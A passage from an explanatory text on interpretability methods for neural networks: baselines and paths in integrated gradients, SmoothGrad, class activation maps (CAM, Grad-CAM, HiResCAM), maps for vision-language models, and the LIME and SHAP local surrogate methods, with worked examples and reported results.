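The attribution in the small network depends on the baseline, the point where the line starts. It is 1 for a baseline of 0, 0.5 for a baseline of 0.5, and 0 for any baseline of 1 or more. Each of these attributions is complete because it equals the change in output from the baseline to the input.

In the loan network, the choice of comparison applicant determines which inputs appear in the explanation. Comparing the applicant (1,1,0) with one who has three noes explains why her score is as high as it is. As we saw earlier, the score comes from her income and payment record. If we instead compare her with an applicant who has three yeses, we learn why her score isn't higher. Collateral contributes −1, and the other two inputs contribute nothing.

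For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. They concede that an image of pure noise also qualifies, so their advice doesn't identify a single baseline. A black baseline also brings back the problem of the black ball, because a black pixel is identical to its baseline and must get an attribution of zero.

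*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews several alternative baselines. An average of the training images, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, may still be unlike any real photograph. A blurred copy of the input keeps its colours but removes its detail. *Expected gradients* average the result over many baselines drawn from the training data, which avoids relying on one arbitrary image but makes it harder to say what the input is being compared with. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the map.

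The path from baseline to input also affects the attributions. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so it gets the full contribution of 1. If we raise x₁ first and then x₂, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

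They justified the straight line by arguing that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). That paper gives four other sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients. Someone who accepts none of these sets still has no reason to prefer the straight line.

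Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up, but a positive contribution doesn't mean that raising the feature further would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods of this type can be no better than guessing for questions about how the score would change. The plain gradient does show this, at least for very small changes to the feature.

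### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might be central to the decision, or the gradients might change so quickly from one image to the next that their values at any one image mean little.

In one experiment, researchers made changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the slopes for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed considerably between versions. The slope changes abruptly whenever a ReLU switches on or off, and a deep network has many ReLUs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that in deep ReLU networks without connections that skip layers, the gradients look more like white noise as layers are added. That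 analysis applies to networks before training, so it shows that the noise can come from the architecture alone.

*SmoothGrad*, the remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image, computes a map, and averages the maps from n noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ).

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best for photographs, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because nobody knew what the correct maps should look like.

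Suppose that, as one pixel brightens, the score rises in a fine zigzag, with slopes that alternate between 3 and −1 over equal distances. The overall slope is 1, but the gradient is always either 3 or −1. SmoothGrad, with noise much wider than each zigzag, gives about 1. This describes the trend better than the gradient does, but it is a less accurate description of what the network does at that exact image. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a different function, f averaged over the noise, as long as one doesn't take absolute values before averaging.

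In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such smoothing reduces faithfulness. They argue that the graininess reflects sharp changes in the function the network has learned and is not just noise. Their measure of complexity, *expected frequency*, is higher when a map contains more fine detail. Their *explanation gap* is the squared difference, summed over the data, between the network's gradients and those of the smoother function that a method implicitly explains. Because this smoother function is usually unknown, they estimate the gap from how much the method changes the expected frequency.

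They also trained networks in which a smooth curve replaced the ReLU's sharp corner:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)).

This function gets closer to a ReLU as β increases. The table shows their results for a small convolutional network trained on photographs, with all values multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: complexity | ReLU: gap | Smooth (β = 0.9): complexity | Smooth: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
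| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

In the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation made the maps simpler but produced a large gap. Changing the activation function nearly halved the complexity of the plain gradient without any gap. On two larger networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights whole regions of an image, had the largest gap.

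The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. It takes the gradient as the standard, so the plain gradient scores perfectly by definition, even when the network is saturated and the gradient is zero. The estimate also compares only how much fine detail two maps contain, so they could highlight opposite corners of a photograph and still have a gap of zero. The small gap for integrated gradients therefore shows that its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's, but not that they highlight the same pixels.

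The smooth networks suggest that some of the graininess is avoidable, but only for someone who can still choose how to train the network. Someone explaining an existing ReLU network must decide whether to explain the prediction for the exact image or for images like it. SmoothGrad suits the second purpose if its noise level matches the range of images they have in mind.

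## How do class activation maps locate the evidence in an image?

Pixel gradients are grainy, and their maps for two different classes often look nearly the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave almost identical images for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Class activation maps avoid this by using a layer near the output instead of the pixels. Units in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and each channel still records where in the image those things appear.

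### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the *class activation map* (CAM) for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, *global average pooling* replaces each channel's map with its average, and each class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), wₖ the channel's weight for the class, and Z the number of positions. Then

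score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can swap the two sums:

score = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

The score is therefore the average of M over all positions. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, M is the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues use a sum in place of the average, which only changes the scale.)

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. One responds to fur and has a weight of 2 for the class "cat", and the other responds to wheels and has a weight of −1.

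| Position | Fur channel | Wheel channel | Class map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network computes the score from the two channel averages as 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which equals the average of the class map. The fur at the top left raises the "cat" score, and the wheel at the bottom right lowers it.

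Each class combines the same channels using its own weights, so the maps for two classes can look quite different. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

The maps also locate objects better than pixel gradients do. In the contest where Simonyan and colleagues had an error rate of 46.4%, CAM's was 42.9%, or 37.1% with special rules for choosing the boxes. Here too, the network was trained only on image labels.

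Most networks of the time didn't end in global average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers, add pooling and retrain. This usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the resulting map explains the modified network, not the original.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. *Grad-CAM* computes the slope of the class score y with respect to every activation in the chosen layer, by backpropagation, and averages the slopes within each channel:

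αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then uses these averages in place of the class weights and sets negative values to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

In a network with global average pooling, each activation affects the score only through its channel's average, so the slope of the score with respect to that activation is wₖ/Z. In the cat example, the slope at every position is 0.5 in the fur channel and −0.25 in the wheel channel. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, a quarter of the CAM values. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM here, except for the final ReLU.

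The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and the wheel disappears from the map. If the photograph had contained no wheel, the score would have been 2 instead of 1, but the Grad-CAM map would have been the same. A reader of the map therefore can't tell that the wheel lowered the score for "cat", or by how much.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only what supports a class, because they expected negative regions to belong to other objects. Removing it raised the localisation error from about 60% to 75% in one of their tests. Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging shows the evidence against a class. In our example, this gives 0 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right.

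Grad-CAM needs no retraining and works on any convolutional network whose gradients we can compute. It located objects about as well as CAM did. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5% and CAM's was 57.2%. With five guesses, the rates were 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 45.1% for CAM.

### How coarse the maps are

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 × 14 positions. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a cell of 16 × 16 pixels, so the map contains 196 values for 50,176 pixels. Software usually enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring values, which makes the heat map look smooth but adds no information. Each cell only approximates the area that its value reflects, because a unit in a deep layer can respond to pixels well outside its own cell.

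Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units respond to simpler patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation steadily worsened the earlier the layer. To add detail, their *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation image. The result shows features such as a tiger cat's stripes, but this detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose images depend rather little on what the network has learned.

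### Averaging can highlight the wrong place

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. This is correct for networks with global average pooling, because they treat all positions alike. Other networks can give the same channel different weights at different positions.

Suppose a network has one channel that responds to fur, with an activation of 4 at both the top left and the bottom right of a 2 × 2 grid. The final layer gives the top-left position a weight of 4 and the other three a weight of 0, so the score of 4 × 4 = 16 comes entirely from the top left. The average slope is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM assigns 4 to both patches of fur, although the network did not use the bottom-right patch. If the bottom-right weight were −2 instead of 0, the average would still be positive, at 0.5, and Grad-CAM would present evidence against the class as evidence for it.

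Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed skipping the average. *HiResCAM* multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

This gives 16 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. The calculation is gradient × input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

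Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raised the score if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. If the network has global average pooling instead, as ResNets and GoogLeNet do, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map when applied to the layer just before the pooling. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee. The proof covers only the step from the last feature maps to the score, not how the network computed those maps from the pixels.

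In a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

People may nevertheless prefer Grad-CAM's less accurate maps. Draelos and Carin asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps, and for most types of object the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines. Draelos and Carin argue that this overlap is the wrong test for an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks.

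### A 2026 variant

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the slopes in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the one to three strongest patterns in the table, which it finds by singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table into simple patterns ordered by strength. It then combines the deepest layer's map with one from a layer with a finer grid.

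The finer grid helps locate small objects. In a grid of Z cells, an object that covers a share ρ of the image occupies about ρ × Z cells. Because the enlarged map always peaks at the centre of a cell, an object smaller than a cell may lie between the possible peaks. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore recommend adding a finer layer when the object occupies fewer than about four cells.

They tested the method on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 ordinary photographs. One measure is how often the map's peak falls inside the target. The other, *lift*, is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the target, divided by the share of the image that the target covers, so an evenly coloured map would score 1.

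| Method | Tumours: peak inside | Tumours: lift | Photographs: peak inside | Photographs: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 1.65 | 89.0% | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 2.02 | 91.4% | 1.63 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 1.72 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 1.71 |

Nearly all the improvement in the peak's position came from the finer layer. Pituitary tumours, for example, covered 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of the deepest layer's 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside them in 1.3% of cases, and the two-layer version's peak did in 27.7%. But a finer layer isn't enough on its own, because the results for tumours became slightly worse when the same team combined two layers using Grad-CAM's single weight per channel.

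A map can localise an object better without explaining the classifier more faithfully. For the photographs, the method keeps only the strongest pattern, which accounts for roughly a third of the gradient's total squared size, so it discards much of what HiResCAM retains. The tumour's outline may also be the wrong standard for judging a map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly from changes in the surrounding tissue, in which case a correct map would score badly.

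### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where the evidence is. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained to recognise bird species. The network classified one photograph as an eared grebe and another as a horned grebe, and one of the two predictions was wrong. Both Grad-CAM maps highlighted the bird and looked almost identical.

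This can happen because the formula for the map adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position, and the sum doesn't show which channels they came from. One species' score might depend on a channel for colour and the other's on a channel for the shape of the head. If both channels respond in the same cells, the two maps will look the same.

We could keep the channels' contributions separate and list the channels that mattered most in each cell. To interpret that list, we would need to know what each channel responds to in general, which is what global methods such as activation maximisation study. A local explanation of what the network detected therefore depends on global explanations of its channels.

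The location of the evidence is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine. It was only 82% accurate on new images, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. They didn't need to know which facial features the network used, because it shouldn't have relied on faces at all.

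In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used Grad-CAM to check that a network for 38 hand signs relies on the hand and not the background. They note that a plausible map isn't evidence of faithfulness, and they add tests that alter the image or the network's weights. A map centred on the hand can rule out reliance on the background, but several of the signs differ only in how far one finger bends, and such a map can't explain why the network chose one of these signs over another.

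### Vision transformers

Class activation maps rely on each position in the last layer still corresponding to a place in the image. This correspondence is less certain in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a *token*. A mechanism called *attention* lets every token take in information from every other token, so the token for one corner may contain evidence from the opposite corner. We can still arrange the tokens in a grid and apply Grad-CAM, but the highlighted patch may not be where the evidence came from.

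*AnswerMap* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Junyi Wu and colleagues in which Grad-CAM had low faithfulness on vision transformers. Methods that combine attention and gradients across layers did best, but were only moderately faithful.

### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that an explanation must then account for the choice of each token from the whole vocabulary, rather than for a fixed class score.

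Early question-answering models did not have this problem because they chose from a list of about 1,000 answers, which Grad-CAM could treat as classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked one such model what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts CAM to models that generate free-form text, explaining one word at a time. Its *token activation map* (TAM) replaces the class weights with the weights that the model's output layer uses for that word, and applies them to the image tokens. Unlike in CAM, the values in the map don't have to add up to the word's score, because the model computes that score at the current position in the text rather than by averaging over the image tokens.

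Earlier words also interfere. If the model has already written "plate", the raw map for "fork" may highlight the plate too. TAM therefore combines the maps of the earlier words, giving more weight to those most related to the current one. It then scales the combined map to fit the raw map as closely as possible and subtracts it. Suppose the raw map for "fork" is 3 on the fork and 2 on the plate, and the combined map is 0 on the fork and 2 on the plate. Subtracting leaves 3 on the fork and 0 on the plate. But if the model had recognised the fork partly because it lay beside a plate, this step would remove real evidence.

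On captioned photographs, TAM improved on earlier methods by 5.45% to 11.0% across seven models. A map scores higher when it matches the outlines of named objects and stays blank for words like "the". Li and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They avoided tests that hide part of the image because the model may then write different text.

Another common approach is to display the model's attention weights. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes the attention from a word to each image token, arranges the values in a grid and enlarges it. The weights show how much the model drew on each token, but not how this affected the answer. This grid can also be coarse. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 reduces an 896 × 896 pixel image to 256 tokens. In a 16 × 16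 grid, each token covers 56 × 56 pixels.

*AnswerMap* builds a map without using the model's internals. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own, and asks whether the object is there. Each cell in the resulting 8×8 grid gets the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the cell gets 0.72. The map takes 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion on the same grid. The method also works on closed models that report the probabilities of their answers.

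To test the maps, the researchers also asked a model to point at the object, and checked how highly each map rated that spot compared with a random one. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, AnswerMap scored 0.82, TAM 0.69, occlusion 0.65 and attention 0.38. Hiding the region AnswerMap highlighted also changed more answers than hiding the regions highlighted by the other methods, although occlusion came close, especially on larger models.

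When an image contains two matching objects, the method also highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross. The map explains the original answer only indirectly, because it shows where the model detects the object when given one strip at a time. The model may have used other evidence, such as the surrounding scene, when given the whole image.

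## How does a local surrogate explain one prediction?

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time, so it can miss evidence that another part duplicates. A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, usually with several parts hidden at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced the best-known such method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means LIME only needs to run the network and doesn't use its weights.

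### LIME, step by step

1. LIME divides the input into features that a person can read. For a photograph, these are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as *superpixels*. For a text, they are the words, even if the network itself works with something less readable.
2. It makes altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, for example by turning patches grey or deleting words. For each copy z, a list z′ of ones and zeros records which features are still on.
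3. It runs the network on every copy and records the score f(z) for the class in question.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If D² is the number of features switched off and σ = 2, a copy with one feature off has a weight of 0.78, and a copy with eight off has 0.14.
5. It fits a linear model g to the weighted scores, using at most K features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

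The last step looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum measures how badly g imitates the network near the input. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

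In one example, the image classifier Inception labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". LIME's highlighted patches included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. But patches can't express every reason for a prediction, such as the overall sepia tone that might lead a network to label a photograph "retro".

*Why Should I Trust You?* also tested whether the explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students had also looked at the photographs for longer by then, which may explain some of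 the change.

### Two choices that change the answer

In the loan network, the explanation depends a lot on the width of the neighbourhood and on what "off" means. For the applicant (1,1,0), the readable features are her own answers: steady income, clean record and no collateral. There are only eight combinations, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. The table gives the coefficients for the decision (1 for "approve", 0 for "reject").

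| Switching an answer off means | Neighbourhood | Steady income | Clean record | No collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing it | Very narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversing it | σ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Reversing it | Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Replacing it with "no" | Very narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replacing it with "no" | σ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Replacing it with "no" | Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

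In a very narrow neighbourhood, only single changes count, so the coefficients show the effect of changing her answers one at a time. In an unlimited neighbourhood, all copies count equally. If "off" means reversing an answer, the network approves one in four copies without collateral and three in four with it, so having no collateral counts against her. If "off" means "no", her collateral answer is already off, so its coefficient is zero at any width.

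All six rows are correct for the comparison they make, but a wide fit can be wrong about the case it is meant to explain. In the third row, the surrogate outputs 0.75 for this applicant, while the network outputs 1.

### What the standard software does with tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived what the default software computes for tables of numbers. The software splits each column into four bins with equal shares of the data, so a readable feature is a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". To make an altered copy, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as "on" if its value is in the same bin as the original.

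The resulting neighbourhood is barely local. With the default width, a copy in which every column has moved to another bin still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy in which none has. The software also samples each column separately, so, like TREPAN, it can combine values that never occur together.

The bins can distort the explanation of even a linear model. Each coefficient in the explanation is the model's weight multiplied by the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average across the other bins. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the model's weight is 1. With four bins, an input of 0.1 gets a coefficient of about 3.3 and an input of −0.1 gets −3.3, because they are on opposite sides of a boundary. With five bins, both are in the middle bin and get 0. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg, changing from four bins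 to five likewise brought every coefficient close to zero. Zero is correct as a comparison with the other bins, since a middling value neither raises nor lowers the output much, but a user would probably take it to mean that the column doesn't matter.

The width of the neighbourhood also affects the coefficients. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the neighbourhood widened, and all of them approached zero at very small widths. The shrinkage seems to come from a penalty on large coefficients that the software applies by default. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) explain in *OptiLIME* that when nearly all the copies have tiny weights, this penalty outweighs the errors and shrinks the coefficients. They recommend removing it, because such penalties are useful for noisy data and a network's outputs contain no noise.

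### Why two runs can disagree

LIME samples its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same input uses different copies. Suppose two runs on the applicant (1,1,0) draw only four copies each, and turning an answer "off" means reversing it.

| | Copies drawn, with the decision | Income | Record | No collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (1,1,0) approve, (0,1,0) reject, (1,0,0) reject, (1,1,1) approve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
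| Run 2 | (1,1,0) approve, (0,1,1) approve, (1,0,1) approve, (0,0,0) reject | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both surrogates match their four copies perfectly, but they differ on collateral. Using all eight copies would resolve this difference, but a photograph with 30 patches has more than a billion combinations, of which LIME typically samples a few thousand.

More samples reduce the disagreement. A wider neighbourhood also reduces it, because more of the copies then have a substantial weight, but Visani and colleagues found that this makes the linear model fit worse. Their method lets the user set a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and then searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. They applied it to a model that uses medical records to predict the risk of death. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old, a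 difference that a single global coefficient would not show.

*Why Should I Trust You?* described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later researchers have often disputed this. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to improve the method and groups its problems into locality, fidelity, readability, stability and speed. Of the 48 variants it lists, 23 address fidelity and 20 address stability. Choosing between the variants is difficult because about half have no public code and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

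### How well a linear surrogate fits a deep network

LIME works well when the model is simple. *Why Should I Trust You?* tested it on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any one prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. It does less well on deep networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) trained networks with more and more hidden layers and used R² to measure how well a linear surrogate matched each network near an input. R² often fell below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers.

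The main experiment used a network with four hidden layers and compared the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which has smooth splits like the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton. Stability here means how similar the coefficients are across repeated runs, and a value of 1 means that the coefficients always have the same proportions.

| Dataset | Linear: fidelity (R²) | Linear: stability | Neural tree: fidelity (R²) | Neural tree: stability |
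|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The network has four hidden layers, but none of these linear scores is below 0.2, so depth alone doesn't determine how well a linear surrogate fits. For California house prices, the linear surrogate gave almost the same coefficients every time but accounted for only 30% of the variation in the network's output, so an explanation can be stable and still fit the network poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own method, the neural tree, fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, but a tree with smooth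 splits is harder to read than a short list of coefficients.

The score also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost any input, so a linear surrogate can fit perfectly there, and it then gives the same information as the gradient. The scores in the table show that the linear fit fails over the larger regions that these surrogates cover. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, expect explanations to be least reliable near the boundaries between classes, which is also where people most want an explanation.

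### Shapley values

LIME's weights and its definition of "off" are rules of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used game theory to divide a prediction among its features in a more principled way. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to share a group's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting increase in winnings. A member's *Shapley value* is their average credit over all possible orders of joining.

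For the loan decision, the "members" are the applicant's three answers, and the "winnings" are the network's average output given the answers revealed so far. We assume that each unrevealed answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Before we know anything about the applicant (1,1,0), the average output is 0.5. Learning that she has a steady income raises it to 0.75, learning that she has no collateral lowers it to 0.5, and learning that she has a clean record raises it to 1.

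| Order in which we learn the answers | Income | Record | No collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, collateral | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Income, collateral, record | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Record, income, collateral | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Record, collateral, income | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Collateral, income, record | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Collateral, record, income | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
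| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

The three averages add up to 0.5, which is the rise from the average output of 0.5 to this applicant's output of 1. With M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S runs over all sets of features that don't include i, and v(S) is the average output when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting attributions *SHAP values*, for Shapley Additive Explanations.

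Collateral scores −1/6, although changing it would not alter this decision. The score is negative because in some orders we learn that collateral is absent while at least one of the other answers is still unknown, which makes approval less likely. A SHAP value therefore measures a feature's average effect on the expected output, and a non-zero value doesn't imply that changing the feature would change the output. SHAP handles duplicated evidence better than occlusion does. For the applicant (1,1,1), it gives each answer 1/6, whereas occlusion gives each zero.

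Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

- the contributions add up to the output, starting from the average;
- a feature that is missing from the input gets zero;
- if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

This uniqueness holds only once we have decided how to fill in the absent features. If we replace them with "no" instead of averaging, the applicant's Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

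When features are related, averaging also requires a choice about how to fill in the absent ones. Suppose the network receives a fourth input, home ownership, but ignores it, and that the applicants who own homes are exactly those with collateral. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average over inputs consistent with the known features. Home ownership then gets a share of the credit, because it reveals whether the applicant has collateral. Software often draws the absent features independently of the known ones instead. Home ownership then correctly gets zero credit, but the average includes homeowners without collateral, even though no such applicants exist.

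### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the average output for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. *KernelSHAP*, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of sets, using the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME. They prove that the fit gives exact Shapley values if it uses every set, has no complexity penalty, and gives a set with s of the M features switched on the weight

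π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly in those two cases.

For the loan applicant, this fixes the constant at 0.5 and makes the three coefficients add up to 0.5. The six remaining sets all have weight 1/3, so an ordinary least-squares fit to their average outputs is enough. Income and record must have the same coefficient, x, because they affect the network's output in the same way, so collateral's coefficient is 0.5 − 2x. The squared error is smallest at x = 1/3, which again gives coefficients of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6.

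With ten features, a set with one feature on has the same weight as a set with nine on, and 70 times the weight of a set with five on, so these weights don't measure closeness to the input. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more features are turned off. SHAP values are local because they explain one prediction, but they compare the input with the whole range of data used for averaging.

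Because KernelSHAP usually samples the sets, its results can also vary between runs. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) added slight noise to the inputs of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar and scored how stable the explanations were, with 1 meaning no change. For a random forest, SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.70. For a neural network, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74. The researchers suggest that SHAP was less stable on the network because it had to rely on KernelSHAP's sampling there, whereas it has an exact method for trees. The test used only 30 cases from a small dataset, so LIME's slight advantage on the network may not hold elsewhere. The paper also cites earlier work showing that someone can deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading results.

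### Rules and counterfactuals

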